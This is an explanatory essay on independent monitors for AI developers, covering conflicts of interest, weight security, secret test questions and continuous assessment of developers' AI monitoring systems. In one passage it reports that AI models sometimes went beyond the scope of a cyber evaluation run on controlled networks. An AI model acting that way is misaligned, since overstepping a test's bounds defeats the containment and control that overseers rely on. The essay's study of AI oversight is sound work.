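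A drawback of legal force is that people speak less freely when their answers could end up in court. Homewood and colleagues note that a review could help establish negligence if it showed that a company knew about a danger and did nothing. Microsoft's technical committee dealt with this by keeping its findings out of evidence. At an AI company, a better compromise might be to let the authority use the findings to enforce the order but restrict their use in private lawsuits, as the Google search judgment does.

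### Finding people who are qualified and independent

In May 2025, Homewood and colleagues compared six types of firm that could review a developer, and none had everything the job requires. AI evaluation firms understood the models but had no experience of compliance reviews, and the largest accounting firms had the opposite problem. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo have learned a good deal since then, but a state would probably still need a joint team, perhaps with a former prosecutor in charge and AI researchers doing the tests.

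The best researchers often have ties to AI developers. Apollo had worked with OpenAI on several studies before its November agreement. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information relayed by thezvi. Even evaluators who take no fee may depend on a developer for computing power and future access. Banning all such ties could leave no eligible monitor who understands the systems.

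To limit a monitor's ties to the developer, a state could collect the fees from the developer and pay the monitor itself. It could also exclude anyone who owns shares in the developer or expects to sell it other services, and require the monitor to wait before joining an AI company. Some senior bank examiners in the United States already have to wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined. Past research with a developer is less worrying, provided the monitor discloses it and someone without that history checks the main findings.

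### Protecting secrets and model weights

Inspecting a developer creates security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run the model without its safeguards, which would be far worse than the theft of most business documents.

But a monitor seldom needs to take the weights off site. METR and Redwood worked under escort on OpenAI's own devices, which never left the building. Charnock and colleagues argue that such arrangements can be safer than remote testing, because the developer does not have to send sensitive access credentials over the internet. They also suggest that an evaluator bound by a waiting period may in some respects be a smaller threat to trade secrets than an employee who can move directly to a competitor. Protecting trade secrets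 is therefore a poor reason to refuse a monitor, though it does justify controls on how the monitor works.

Monitors also have secrets to protect, above all their test questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes methods that let an outsider test a model without revealing the questions to its developer. In one biosecurity test, the protected computation took just over a minute. Such methods would help a monitor check what a model can do, but not whether staff responded to an alert.

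Outside tests can go wrong. In August 2026 AISI told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had sometimes gone beyond the scope of a cyber evaluation AISI was running on controlled networks built to resemble real ones. A monitor that tests hacking ability would need containment at least as good as the developer's and a duty to report its own failures.

### Keeping up with the models

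METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring system while OpenAI was expanding it, so they assessed the version that existed on or before 21 July. The system had changed by the time the public read about the flaws in October. An annual review would be even more out of date. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and extra investigations after serious incidents.

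That recommendation fits AI development better than the 12-month cycle that Homewood and colleagues suggested a year earlier, but it requires many more people. AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent AI audits, has set out four levels of assurance, from an audit over a limited period to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. A monitor appointed after a containment failure would need to check the systems that failed at a level near the top of that scale, but could review less urgent promises once or twice a year.

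A monitor will also need AI to read the records. METR's team had so much material after the Hugging Face attack that it gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones quotes one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' work often missed key details or was wrong. The order should therefore provide funding for enough people to check by hand a sample of the AI's findings and a sample of the logs in which it found nothing.
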